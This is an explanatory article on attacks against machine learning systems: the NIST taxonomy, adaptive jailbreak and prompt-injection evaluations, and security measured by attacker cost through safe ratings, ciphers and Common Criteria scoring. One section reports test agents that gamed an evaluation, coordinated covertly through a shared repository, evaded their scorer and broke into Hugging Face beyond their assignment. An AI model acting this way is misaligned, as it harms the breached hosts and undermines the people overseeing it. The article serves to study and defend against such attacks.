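# Compromise of machine learning systems by adversaries, and security measured by the attacker's resources

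## What it means to compromise a machine learning system

A machine learning system is a program that learns from data how to do its job. Such systems filter email, recognise faces, help steer cars and answer questions in ordinary language. Attackers can break into them as they would any other software, but they can also exploit the learning itself, because no one wrote down the rules the system follows or can fully check them. Adversarial machine learning is the field that studies attacks on the learning and the defences against them.

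### How developers build and run a model

The core of the system is the model, a mathematical function with adjustable numbers inside it. Lohn (2020) puts their count at anywhere from a few to hundreds of billions in *Hacking AI*, a Georgetown University primer for policymakers. To set these numbers, a training program runs the model on an example, measures how far the output is from the desired one, and shifts each number slightly in the direction that reduces the error. It then repeats this with more examples. As Lohn points out, this process cannot distinguish useful patterns from harmful ones, so the model learns whatever patterns the data contain.

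A model's weights are the numbers it learns during training. For practical purposes the weights are the model, because anyone who has the file containing them can copy it, run the model on suitable hardware and alter it with further training.

Developers train a large language model, the kind behind a chatbot, in stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in text collected mostly from the internet. This gives it broad abilities, including some the developers do not want. The developers then train it further on example answers written by people. In the last stage, people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which answer they prefer, and the developers train the language model to produce answers that the second model scores highly. Much of a chatbot's tendency to refuse dangerous requests comes from these later stages.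 This later training curbs the unwanted abilities but does not reliably remove them, which is why attackers try to bring them back.

When someone sends the finished model a query, the weights usually stay fixed. The model computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again until the answer is complete. The input often starts with a system prompt, which contains instructions from the company that built a product on the model. The software may also add documents or web pages relevant to the user's question. The model receives all of this as one stream of text, with no separate channels for instructions and information.

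An AI agent is a program that runs a model in a loop and lets it act. The model's output might request a web search or a computer command. The program carries out the request, adds the result to the model's input, and runs the model again. An agent can therefore send money or delete files, whereas a chatbot can only write about doing so.

Developers protect a deployed model with several safeguards. Refusal training is built into the model's weights. Separate classifier models screen inputs and outputs. Staff and software monitor accounts for signs of abuse and close some of them, and the operator can limit how many queries a user sends or what an agent has permission to access. If the developer publishes the weights, refusal training is the only one of these safeguards that remains, and anyone who downloads the weights can remove it with further training.

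### Four places to attack

An attacker, or adversary, is a person or group that deliberately tries to steal a system or make it act against the interests of its owner or users. The attacker compromises the system by controlling, corrupting, bypassing or stealing some or all of it. For example, someone who gets a chatbot to give a single forbidden answer has compromised its safeguards, even though the rest of the system is unaffected.

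The simplest way to sort these attacks is by what the attacker touches. Many touch only the input. A common image classifier labelled a photograph of a university building a castle, with 85.8 percent confidence. After Lohn altered the photograph in ways a human eye would hardly notice, the classifier labelled it a triceratops, with 99.9 percent confidence. Lohn used published techniques and a free online processor. Jailbreaks and prompt injection also work through the input. In a jailbreak, a user gets a model to answer requests that its safeguards should block. In prompt injection, the attacker plants instructions in material that the model will read.

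Other attackers target the training data, which is called data poisoning. They place chosen examples where a developer will collect them, and the model learns what they want it to. This too can happen without a break-in, since much of the data comes from public websites.

An attacker with access to a model's weights can steal or change them. An attacker may be able to change weights without breaking in, because some companies let customers fine-tune a hosted model, and anyone can publish a doctored model for others to download.

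Attackers can also target the ordinary software and staff around the model. A stolen password, an unpatched server or a bribed engineer can give them access to everything else. They can also combine routes. Lohn describes an attacker who wants a spy drone to misidentify its targets. The attacker breaks into the drone's manufacturer to copy the model, then works out at leisure which inputs will fool it.

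### What attackers want

The current reference for sorting attacks comes from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, classify them by the type of system, the stage of its life at which the attack happens, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. They separate predictive systems, which label or forecast, from generative ones, which produce text, images and the like. For generative systems they list four goals:

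- In an integrity violation the attacker makes the system perform wrongly in a way that suits the attacker, such as a chatbot that gives a false summary of a document.
- In an availability breakdown the attacker keeps other people from getting timely use of the system, for instance by setting it long and pointless tasks.
- In a privacy compromise the attacker obtains restricted information, which may be a user's email, the training data or the weights themselves. Traditional computer security calls this goal confidentiality.
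- In misuse enablement the attacker gets around technical restrictions that the owner placed on the system's use.

Integrity, availability and confidentiality are old categories of computer security, while misuse is new. In a typical misuse attack, the attacker is a user of the system who gets exactly the answer he asked for, and the harm may fall on people who have never used it. An attacker can use a single technique for several goals. For example, instructions hidden in a web page can switch off a chatbot's search function, slant its answers or make it send private data to a stranger.

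Vassilev and colleagues leave attacks on the platforms that host AI systems to existing cybersecurity taxonomies. That is sensible for a catalogue of techniques specific to machine learning, but too narrow for judging how secure a system is. A company loses the same file whether an attacker steals its weights with a stolen password or an ingenious mathematical attack, and a sensible attacker will choose the method that takes fewer resources. Compromise therefore has to include attacks on the servers and the staff.

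### Threat models, and what the attacker knows

No system is secure against everybody, so a claim of security has to come with a threat model, which is a description of who the attacker is, what they want, and what access and resources they have. For example, a defence that stops a teenager with a free account from defeating a chatbot may not stop an intelligence service that has recruited someone on the company's staff.

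In the NIST taxonomy, an attacker of a generative system may be able to send queries, alter documents that the model will later read, control some of the training data, or modify the weights. Each kind of access makes different attacks possible. For example, prompt injection through a web page requires control of the page but not an account with the chatbot.

Attacks also differ in how much the attacker knows about the system, which is separate from how much access they have. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the system fully, including its design and training data, though in practice the weights matter most. An attacker who has the weights can calculate how each small change to an input would change the output, and use the results to push the system toward the desired error. Lohn's triceratops was made this way. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about the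 system's internals and has to learn by sending queries and studying the replies. In a gray-box attack, the attacker has partial knowledge, such as a model's design but not its weights.

Black-box attacks are more realistic than white-box attacks when a company keeps the model on its own servers. Researchers still study white-box attacks because they show how a system performs in the worst case. Vassilev and colleagues include adaptive attacks in this category, where the attacker knows the defence and changes the attack to suit it. Keeping the weights secret also protects a model less than it seems to, because an attacker can develop an input on an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download, and then try it on a closed model, where it sometimes works.

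The five headings of the NIST taxonomy include what an attacker knows and can reach, but none covers the attacker's money or time. This omission matters in practice, since Vassilev and colleagues themselves warn that current testing methods may miss weaknesses that could be exploited by people with more time, resources or luck than the testers.

### Hard cases

If a car's vision system misreads a stop sign because snow covers half of it, the system has not been compromised, because nobody attacked it. Vassilev and colleagues likewise exclude plain inaccuracy from their subject. If someone had designed a sticker to cause the same misreading, the system would have been compromised, although the car would behave identically. The distinction determines what a test can prove. A developer can estimate the rate of accidental errors under ordinary conditions from enough driving. But an attacker searches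 for a rare input that causes a failure and then uses it in every attack, so a system with a very low error rate on ordinary roads can still fail almost every time it encounters the right sticker.

A case is harder to classify when a user gets harmful help without bypassing anything. Say he openly asks a chatbot for a letter that will frighten an elderly relative into handing over money, and the chatbot writes it. If the developer put no restriction on such requests, the user has done something bad and the developer may have made a bad decision, but nobody has compromised the system. This is consistent with the NIST definition of misuse enablement, which requires that the attacker deliberately circumvent a restriction. If a filter existed but missed the request, the filter made an error of the kind discussed above. The user does compromise the system if he deliberately gets around the safeguard,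 whether by disguising the request, leading up to it with a series of innocent questions, or resending it until random variation in the output lets it through. Training the refusals out of an open-weight model also counts as a compromise, even though the developer released the weights.

A model released with no restrictions cannot be jailbroken, so the number of jailbreaks is a poor measure of how much harm a model does.

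In the hardest case, from July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets for much of the industry. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) described the agents as having escaped OpenAI's control. Two researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and a colleague from Redwood Research wrote the fullest outside account, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

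OpenAI had given the agents a test of hacking skill. Each had to break into a target program through a specified weakness and retrieve a piece of data, called the flag, as proof. The test's designers estimated that some 30 to 40 percent of the targets could not be broken in the specified way. Agents stuck with impossible tasks began to look for ways to cheat. OpenAI meant the agents to work in isolation, but they found that they could communicate through a shared software repository, and about 1,200 of them used it to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files. They soon worked out how to produce the flags without doing the tasks, but held back because they believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify them. OpenAI ran no such check. About 700 agents then attacked Hugging Face, and METR judged that they did so mainly to learn how the scorer worked. The agents'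 recorded reasoning shows that they recognised the attack as outside their assignment.

Hugging Face was clearly compromised. The agents reached private repositories and database records on its servers, and it makes no difference to Hugging Face that the intruders were software. They also abused OpenAI's repository, so part of OpenAI's infrastructure was compromised too.

The models themselves were not compromised, because they were not serving an outside attacker's purposes. METR attributes about 95 percent of the agents to an internal research model and the rest to GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that OpenAI had released to the public. Nobody is known to have poisoned the models' training data, altered their weights or fed them instructions from outside. Nobody bypassed the classifiers that normally screen GPT-5.6 Sol for hacking, because OpenAI had switched them off for the test. The models failed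 to keep to their instructions, and OpenAI failed to contain them. The nearest human parallel to the models' behavior is an employee who breaks the rules without having been bribed or deceived.

This verdict is harder to defend because agents on the message board took requests and assignments from other agents, and some gave up their own chance of passing the test under pressure from others. Text from a third party was steering models away from the task their operator had set, as in prompt injection. If a human intruder had posted those messages, the agents that obeyed would have been compromised, and their transcripts might have looked much the same. The verdict therefore depends on where the messages came from, and here they came from other copies of the same models under the same test.

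The evidence on this point is good but not conclusive. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 transcripts. They believe that the agents in this set account for well over 95 percent of the relevant activity on the board, but that the transcripts capture only a bit over 90 percent of it because many have gaps. They relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation, to read the transcripts, and they list its unreliability among the limits of their work. Their remit did not include how the behaviour arose in training. Their report contains no sign of outside interference, but they did not check the training data for it.

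## Security measured by what an attack costs

Burglars with enough time and the right tools can open any safe, so buyers compare safes by how long they resist attack. On the attacker-resources view, a computer system is likewise secure to the extent that breaking it takes more resources than the relevant attackers can or will spend. Safe makers, cryptographers and computer scientists developed parts of this idea long before anyone applied it to machine learning.

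### Safes and ciphers

Underwriters Laboratories (UL), an American testing organisation, rates burglary-resistant safes by having people attack them. In its ratings, according to the retailer Safes and More, TL stands for hand and power tools, TR for cutting torches, and TX for torches and explosives. The number in each rating is the minimum time in minutes that the safe should resist. The classes in UL (2009) run from TL-15, for which testers attack only the door and front face, to TXTL-60X6, for which they also attack the body.

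For a TL-30 rating, two testers have 30 minutes of "net working time" to get into the safe, according to *A TL Rated Safe Guide* by the manufacturer American Security Safes. The clock runs only while a tool is on the safe. If a drill bit breaks, the clock stops until the testers have changed it, so a 15-minute rating means a much longer actual attack, as the retailer Dean Safe points out. A UL rating therefore includes a threat model, which specifies the number of attackers, their tools, the part of the safe they attack and how long they work on it. Insurers may require a TL-listed safe for some levels of coverage.

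In cryptography the idea goes back at least to 1883, when the Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs published a list of requirements for military ciphers. A cipher had to be unbreakable in practice, even if not in mathematical theory, and it had to stay secure if the enemy captured the system. Its security therefore had to rest on a key that the users could easily change. An army can count the possible keys and work out how long the enemy would need to try them all, but it has no comparable way to measure how hard it would be for the enemy to learn a secret that thousands of soldiers know.

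In 1949 the American mathematician Claude Shannon precisely distinguished ciphers that are secure in theory from those that are secure only in practice. A cipher has perfect secrecy if an eavesdropper learns nothing about the message from the intercepted text, however much computing power he has. It has practical secrecy, which is weaker, if the intercepted text determines the message but finding it would take more work than the eavesdropper can do. Shannon proposed measuring this work in hours, as a function of the amount of text intercepted. Nearly all ciphers in use today offer only practical secrecy.

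### From ciphers to computers

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) sets out eight design principles for secure computers and considers two more from physical security. One of these is that a designer should compare the work factor, the cost of getting around a protection, with the resources of a potential attacker. The paper gives the example of a four-letter password, for which there are 26⁴ = 456,976 possibilities. An intruder who typed one every ten seconds would need 53 days to try them all, so the password might be good enough against him. An industrial spy whose computer tried a million a second would finish in under half a second.

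Saltzer and Schroeder doubted that the work factor would be much use for computers in general. An attacker can guess a password by trying the possibilities, and a designer can count them. But many computer protections can't be defeated this way. The attacker has to wait for the hardware to fail or look for a mistake in the software, and nobody can reliably estimate how long that will take. Experience at the time supported their doubts. Cryptosmith's *Security Design Principles* recounts that "tiger teams" of testers in the early 1970s kept finding flaws that let them into computer systems, and that there was too little experience to estimate work factors well.

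Eighteen years later, Littlewood, Brocklehurst and colleagues (1993), in *Towards Operational Measures of Computer Security*, tried to measure security with methods from reliability engineering, where engineers describe a machine by how long it runs before it fails. Time does not work for security, because a system that nobody attacks can run forever without a breach. So they replaced time with the attacker's effort, which covers money, hours, skill and even practice on a different system. A bribe also counts as effort, although it takes no time to offer, and its chance of success depends on its size. They described a system by a function *R*(*e*), the probability that it survives when attackers spend effort *e*, and by the average effort needed for the next breach.

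Littlewood and colleagues complained that the official ratings of the day, the US government's Orange Book levels, reflected which safeguards the developers had built in. A buyer could not tell from the levels whether a higher-rated system was harder to break. They called their own proposal tentative and left most of its questions for experiments. Olovsson, Jonsson and colleagues (1995) followed with two experiments on the problems of measuring attackers' effort and reward, reported in *Towards operational measures of computer security*.

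### How evaluators score an attack

Laboratories that certify products under the Common Criteria, an international standard for computer security, already grade attacks by effort. Their manual, Common Criteria's *CEM:2022* (2022), has them award points for what an attacker needs in order to find a weakness and exploit it:

| Factor | Lowest score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | A day or less: 0 | More than six months: 19 |
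| Expertise | Layman: 0 | Experts in several fields: 8 |
| Knowledge of the product | Public information: 0 | Secrets known to a few individuals: 11 |
| Window of opportunity | Unlimited access: 0 | At least a month of access, or 100 samples: 10 |
| Equipment | Standard: 0 | Several kinds of specially made equipment: 9 |

Evaluators add up the points for the resources an attack requires. An attack that scores below 10 requires only "Basic" attack potential, and one that scores 25 or more is "Beyond High". The most demanding level of assessment requires a product to withstand every attack that scores below 25, so a product fails that level if an attack that scores 21 works. An attacker can often substitute one resource for another, such as better equipment for time, so evaluators use the combination with the lowest total.

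Other certifiers use variants of the same scale. *Application of Attack Potential to Hardware Devices with Security Boxes* (2025), guidance from the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, has nearly the same factors. A comparison by the industry body GlobalPlatform (2026) shows that the smartcard industry scores finding an attack separately from carrying it out. This distinction matters when attackers can reuse what they find.

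According to the manual, the point values are "not mathematically proven" and may need adjusting for a particular technology, and several weaknesses together can be easier to exploit than their separate scores suggest. The scale is best read as a disciplined way for experts to compare opinions about effort, since points don't convert to dollars at a fixed rate.

### The argument in four premises

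The attacker-resources view has since reached AI policy. ARI's *Securing AI Through Defense in Depth*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, recommends making attacks so difficult, expensive or risky that adversaries avoid them or fail, since defenders cannot remove every weakness. The full argument for judging systems this way has four premises:

1. Anyone with enough resources can break any practical system.
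2. Attackers have limited means and take the cheapest path.
3. Defenders can raise the cost of that path at a price they can afford.
4. Defenders can estimate the cost.

If all of these are true, the question "is it secure?" has no useful yes-or-no answer, so people should compare the cost of breaking a system with what its likely attackers have and what they stand to gain. The argument needs every premise. If people could buy unbreakable systems, they should do that. If attackers had unlimited means, no cost would be high enough to stop them. If defenders could not afford to raise the cost, or had no idea what it was, they could not act on the comparison.

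### When an attack pays

An attack pays, on average, if

*p* × *G* > *C* + *F*

where *p* is the chance of success, *G* is the attacker's gain, *C* is the cost of the attack, and *F* is the expected penalty, which is the chance of getting caught multiplied by how bad that would be. Gain need not be money, since Littlewood and colleagues count revenge, curiosity and personal satisfaction among an attacker's rewards. The owner's loss does not appear in the formula at all. A vandal might do a million dollars of damage for an evening's amusement, so an owner who judges the danger by the size of his own loss may badly misjudge who will attack.

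Many attackers can try again when they fail. If each try costs *c* and succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the expected cost of a success is

*c* / *p*

Suppose each try succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, and let *N* be the expected number of tries until one succeeds. The attacker always makes the first try, and with probability 1 − *p* it fails and he expects to need *N* more. So *N* = 1 + (1 − *p*)*N*, which gives *N* = 1/*p*. If a try costs $2 and works one time in a hundred, a success costs $200 on average.

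The Common Criteria manual contains an example that shows how much depends on the word "independently". Users of a system choose pass numbers of at least four digits, with no repeated digits and no runs such as 3456. If a user picks only four digits, there are 5,026 possibilities. The terminal locks for an hour after six wrong guesses, but it resets the count after five minutes, so an attacker can make five guesses every five minutes without triggering the lock. An attacker who guessed at random each time, forgetting what he had tried, would need 5,026 minutes on average, or about 84 hours. One who crosses off his failures needs half of that, about 42 hours. The manual's authors conclude that a layman could do this within days, and they rate the attack at a single point. (Their own table appears to give two, but the attack is trivial either way.)

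Attackers who learn from failure can therefore do better than *c*/*p*, but they can also do worse, because a sensible attacker tries her best ideas first and each new attempt may be less promising than the last. Littlewood and colleagues, who point this out, did not know which effect would be stronger. They also considered the simplest model of many attackers, in which a thousand people who each spend a day are as dangerous as one person who spends a thousand days. They doubted this model because different attackers are likely to try many of the same things.

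Defenders can also win by interrupting an attack. A protection that will eventually give way is good enough if

protection time > detection time + response time

When Common Criteria evaluators judge the window of opportunity, they treat a two-week attack on a key as impossible if the owner changes the key every week. They do the same if regular patrols would discover an intruder before he finished, but they give no credit for patrols when the attacker can work over a network.

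Detection is also harder in a computer than in a building. A burglar who forces open a filing cabinet damages it, and the next person to open it will notice. Saltzer and Schroeder warned that a clever computer intruder can undo the damage and alter the records of the break-in. If the owner never detects the attack, the detection time is infinite and no finite protection is enough.

### A safe and a guard's rounds

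Suppose a jeweller keeps $60,000 of stock in a TL-30 safe, and the likely burglars would need 30 minutes to open it. A guard walks past every 40 minutes, and the police arrive 8 minutes after he calls them. Burglars who start just after he passes have 48 minutes before the police arrive, 18 more than they need.

Burglars who do not know his schedule have to start at a random moment. They succeed only if they begin within 18 minutes of his last visit, because a later start leaves them less than 30 minutes before the police come. Their chance of success is 18/40, or 45 percent. If their tools cost $5,000 and they count an arrest as a loss of $100,000, their expected gain is 0.45 × $60,000 = $27,000, and their expected costs are $5,000 for the tools plus 0.55 × $100,000 = $55,000 for the risk of arrest. On average, they would lose $33,000.

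Now suppose they first spend $2,000 watching the guard for a week. They learn when he passes, are almost certain to succeed, and get $60,000 after spending $7,000 in total.

The jeweller can have the guard walk past every 20 minutes. The police will then arrive at most 28 minutes after the burglars start, and the safe will hold with 2 minutes to spare. But the burglars could offer the guard $10,000 to miss one round, which would again give them up to 48 minutes. If he accepts and keeps quiet, they spend $15,000 on tools and the bribe, and the burglary is profitable again. The safe is the same in every case, so the jeweller cannot judge how secure the stock is from the safe's rating alone.

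### The cipher that nobody can break

The one-time pad is a counterexample to the claim that anyone with enough resources can break any system. Two people share a list of random letters as long as their message. They use each letter once, to shift one letter of the message, and then destroy the list. An eavesdropper who intercepts three letters cannot tell whether they stand for YES, NOT or any other three letters, because exactly one list would turn each possible message into the intercepted text, and all lists are equally likely. Shannon proved that the pad has perfect secrecy, so even unlimited computing power would not help the eavesdropper.

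He also proved that perfect secrecy requires at least as many possible keys as possible messages. In practice, someone has to make, carry, guard and destroy a page of secret key for every page of text, and a spy can rob the courier, bribe the clerk or wait for a mistake. During the Second World War the Soviet Union issued some pages of its pads twice, and American codebreakers later read part of the traffic. The system around an unbreakable cipher can still fail, and Saltzer and Schroeder had this danger in mind when they warned that concentrating on mechanisms that are "logically impossible to defeat" can create false confidence in the whole.

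That reply defends the premise for systems that include people, but does not prove it. Littlewood and colleagues defined the system broadly enough to include bribery and blackmail, but still asked whether a breach becomes certain as effort grows without limit, and thought an attacker might plausibly believe that it does not. The premise is also suspiciously hard to refute, since whenever a system survives an attack, someone can say that the attacker needed more resources.

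Saltzer and Schroeder reported that penetration tests of many different general-purpose systems had all succeeded, and that nobody knew a complete method for building a large system without flaws. This makes it unreasonable to assume that a practical system is unbreakable, which is reason enough to ask what resources an attack would require.

### Attackers who do not count the cost

Some attackers seem not to care how much money, time or risk an attack involves. An intelligence service may pay far more for a secret than any criminal could earn from it, a fanatic may welcome prison, and a hobbyist may enjoy the hours of work that are supposed to deter him. A defender who weighs the attacker's gain against these deterrents will mispredict what such people do, unless he puts an absurdly high value on the gain.

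An attacker who is indifferent to cost still has limited resources. He cannot hire experts who do not exist or fit a two-week attack into one week. The defender therefore has to ask whether he has the resources for the attack, rather than whether it is worth his while. This standard is harder to meet, because threats of punishment and small increases in the attack's cost no longer help. Common Criteria evaluators take a similar approach. Their manual treats motivation as a guide to how much expertise and equipment an attacker is likely to acquire, and its points then measure the expertise and equipment.

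Attackers may not take the cheapest path available. They take the cheapest one they know about and ignore many others open to them. Cormac Herley, a security researcher at Microsoft, mentions that he used a six-letter, lower-case password at a major online retailer for fifteen years without incident. Assuming that attackers will find the cheapest path is cautious, which makes sense for a bank vault but may be wasteful for a shopping account.

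### What defenders can afford

Passwords are the best example of how defenders can make an attack much harder with little effort. Each extra random letter adds one keystroke for the user and multiplies the attacker's work by 26. At a million guesses a second, trying every four-letter password takes half a second, while trying every twelve-letter password takes about 3,000 years. Nobody has found a safeguard for machine learning models with a comparable ratio of attacker's work to defender's work.

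A defender has to consider every path and an attacker needs only one, so the work of defence adds up even for passwords. The usual advice is to have a different strong password for every account. According to Herley (2016), in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, a user who followed it for 100 accounts would have to memorise as much random information as there is in the first 1,362 digits of pi. ARI gives a military example, in which Ukraine hid drones in freight trucks, had them driven close to a Russian air base, and launched them at the bombers there. Russia could have searched every truck entering the country, but the cost would have been exorbitant.

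Defenders can reply that they only need to raise the cost of the attack paths that their likely attackers could otherwise afford, and that money spent on any other path is wasted. This is a good reply if they know which paths those are. How affordable defence is therefore depends on how well defenders can estimate the cost of attacks.

### Tested prices are upper bounds

Herley's paper contains the most serious objection to such estimates. Watching someone break a system shows that it is insecure, but no observation shows that a system is secure, because someone may break it tomorrow. So nobody can refute a claim that a measure is necessary for security. To refute the claim that passwords must have more than six letters, for instance, someone would have to show that a password of six or fewer letters will never fail. Defenders can therefore keep adding measures to the list, and no evidence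 ever requires them to remove one. A single successful attack does, however, refute a claim that a measure is sufficient.

Herley's argument also applies to prices, though he does not make this point himself. If testers break into a system for $10,000, that price is only an upper bound on the true cost, because someone else may find a way to do it for $50. If the testers spend $10,000 and fail, they do not have even an upper bound, and know only that they would have needed more money using the same methods. The same is true of the two testers who spend half an hour on a safe.

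Certification has the same problem. FMV, the Swedish defence agency that also certifies computer products, notes in its guidance that evaluators typically will not recognise vulnerabilities that need very high attack potential to exploit. Some of these may be hard to exploit only because nobody has found them yet. Once someone publishes a finished tool, the attack takes far fewer resources, and a layman may be able to carry it out, even though the product has not changed.

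Still, a price is a better kind of claim than most of those Herley criticises, because a cheaper attack would refute the claim that no attack on a system costs less than $10,000. *Guarantees in Security* (2024) argues that security claims should develop as scientific theories do in Karl Popper's account, with researchers improving them by finding counterexamples. Herley himself says that probabilistic methods become very useful in practice once defenders assume realistic limits on what attackers can do, know and spend. A defender can make an estimate more informative by publishing who did the testing, how long they had and what access they were given.

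The amount testers spend to break into a system is much better evidence against its security than for it. If they got in for $200 and the likely attackers are criminals with thousands to spend, the system is not secure against those attackers, and it stays that way until the owner fixes the flaw, whatever later tests find. If the testers needed $2 million, they have shown that one route is expensive, but a cheaper one may exist.

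## Why no defence has made models invulnerable

The attacker-resources view assumes that anyone with enough resources can break any practical system. In machine learning, most of the evidence for this comes from published defences that other researchers then broke, beginning with defences for image classifiers.

### Small changes that move a classifier's output

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered, often imperceptibly, so that a model gets it wrong. Lohn's triceratops was one. Nicholas Carlini, a security researcher, shows another in his talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, a subtly altered photograph of a tabby cat that a leading classifier labels as guacamole.

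Ian Goodfellow and colleagues offered a simple explanation in 2015. Imagine a classifier that multiplies each brightness value in the image by a weight and adds up the results:

score = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ

An attacker who may change each value by at most *ε* moves every value by *ε* in the direction that lowers the score. The score then falls by *ε* times the sum of the sizes of the weights. A colour photograph 224 pixels square has 150,528 values, so if every weight has size 1, the score falls by 150,528*ε*. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out, and typically move the score by only about 388*ε*, because 388 is roughly the square root of 150,528. The attacker's change therefore moves the score about 388 times as far, which is why a classifier can cope with random grain in a photograph but still fail when an attacker alters it.

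Real networks are more complicated than this sum, but for small changes to the input they behave enough like it for the attack to work, and the attacker can recalculate after each small step. The attacker uses the same calculation that developers use in training, but adjusts the input instead of the weights and tries to increase the error. As Carlini points out, anyone who can train a model this way can use the same method to attack it. Ordinary software has no equivalent, so people have to find its bugs one by one.

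### A decade of broken image defences

Many early defences made this calculation fail, so standard attacks could not make progress. In 2018 Anish Athalye, Carlini and David Wagner examined nine defences that a leading conference had just accepted. Seven relied on what the researchers called obfuscated gradients, which hide the direction of the error from the attacker but leave the error in place. The researchers broke six of these defences completely and the seventh partially.

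The attackers succeeded because they were adaptive, meaning that they designed each attack around the defence. Kerckhoffs's rule applies here too, because a defence that stops only attackers who don't know about it depends on secrecy, which it loses when it is published.

Carlini shows that an attack can need very little adaptation to break a defence. A model protected by a defence from a top security conference classified 92 percent of ordinary test images correctly. When he ran the defence authors' own attack on it, accuracy rose to nearly 100 percent, although an attack is supposed to lower it. He changed one character of code to reverse the direction of the attack, and accuracy fell to 5 percent.

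One defence, adversarial training, has brought a real gain. The developer generates new attacks throughout training and teaches the model to classify the altered images correctly. In *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses*, Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) compared two versions of a small image classifier. The ordinary version classified 93 percent of unaltered images correctly and 2 percent of attacked ones. The adversarially trained version classified 83 percent and 52 percent correctly. Adversarial training therefore lowered accuracy on unaltered images by ten percentage points, and the model still misclassified nearly half of the attacked images.

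According to Carlini, the best published results on this kind of test improved steadily until about 2020 and then levelled off, although researchers have written more than 9,000 papers on the problem. He concedes that they may have set themselves too hard a task, because they assume an attacker who has the whole model and can change any pixel.

### Twelve defences for language models

When researchers turned to language models, many stopped testing defences against adaptive attackers. They used fixed lists of old attacks, or ran standard attack programs without adjusting them to the defence. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 such defences with four families of attack (gradient-based, reinforcement-learning, search-based and human), choosing the ones most likely to work against each defence.

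The original evaluations of most of the 12 defences found attack success rates near zero, but the team's attacks succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of the 12. Circuit Breakers, which trains a model to resist jailbreaks, failed on every request in the test. MetaSecAlign, which trains a model to ignore injected instructions, let through 2 percent of a fixed set of attacks and 96 percent of adaptive ones.

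The table gives results for seven defences against prompt injection, on two models. An attack counts as successful if any of up to 800 tries worked. The last column shows how many ordinary tasks an agent running on Gemini 2.5 Pro completed with the defence switched on.

| Defence | Fixed attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Adaptive attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Adaptive attack, GPT-5 Mini | Ordinary tasks completed |
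|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 75% | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 47% | 75% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 69% | 73% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 75% | 72% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 56% | 59% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 81% | 39% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 71% | 58% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 49% | 39% |

The fixed attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini, even with no defence, so a developer who relied on it would have judged the unprotected model safe. The adaptive attack broke the same model in three scenarios out of four. PIGuard resisted attacks best on Gemini, but the agent then completed barely half as many tasks as it did without PIGuard. Nasr and colleagues expect that a bigger budget would also break GPT-5 Mini in most of the remaining scenarios, but they did not test this.

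They also held a contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes, and the participants beat every challenge. In the 29 scenarios that both people and the search program attacked, at least one person succeeded in each, while the program succeeded in 69 percent. The comparison favours the people because it combines the results of many participants but counts only a single run of the program. The best individual who tried all 29 succeeded in 75 percent.

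The team left out one kind of defence, in which an agent decides what to do before it reads any outside text. An attacker who controls only that text can't change the plan, so the attack would have failed in most of the test scenarios. Such agents are useful only for tasks they can plan in advance. Still, leaving them out means the study's result covers only the 12 defences it tested.

### Defences published since

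Newer work has largely accepted the criticism. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026), which breaks and rebuilds a defence against jailbreaks, treats adaptive testing as a condition for credible claims. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) retests seven of the original 12 defences, proposes a new one, and warns that a defence chosen for its results on fixed attacks can fail against an adaptive attacker. *RAISED* (2026) claims only that its defence resists fixed attacks. It also reports trying an adaptive attack program, but against most configurations the program never got the partial success it needed to improve, and the paper does not count this as evidence of robustness.

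The results in *AttriGuard* (2026) look stronger. Adaptive attackers with 200 tries succeeded in 6.56 percent of cases on a Gemini model and 9.84 percent on a Llama model, and a larger budget did not help them. However, AttriGuard's developers chose the attacks themselves, and most of the 12 defences looked at least this good before other people attacked them.

Protections outside the model have a better record so far. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) reports more than 20,000 attacks on nine set-ups in which a model had to keep secrets. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually broke. Ordinary program code that checked each answer before sending it let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. But the code could search for a known string, and bad advice has no such string to search for.

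*Composable Trust for Language Models* (2026) claims a mathematical proof for one of its protections. That protection also held in adaptive tests, though one of these used only 30 scenarios and a budget of 10. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) proposed a way to test the more ambitious systems that control an agent's actions from outside. At the time, it was still unknown whether those systems would survive a strong adaptive attack.

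Models have also improved. Fewer than 1 percent of the attacks carried over from a large public contest succeed against some recent ones. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) tested whether this meant the problem was solved. They gave teams of AI agents up to 320 tries at each of 100 scenarios. Google's Gemini 4 Argon withstood the attack in 66 scenarios and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 10. Three open-weight models, Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, each withstood it in one.

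The test was deliberately severe. The researchers turned off the classifiers and other outside protections on the Gemini models, and they had the attackers aim for harmless actions so that a model could not resist an attack just by recognising danger. A finished product might do better. Still, the best of these models failed in a third of the scenarios, and without outside protections, none of the models in the tests described here withstood every adaptive attack.

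### What can be proved

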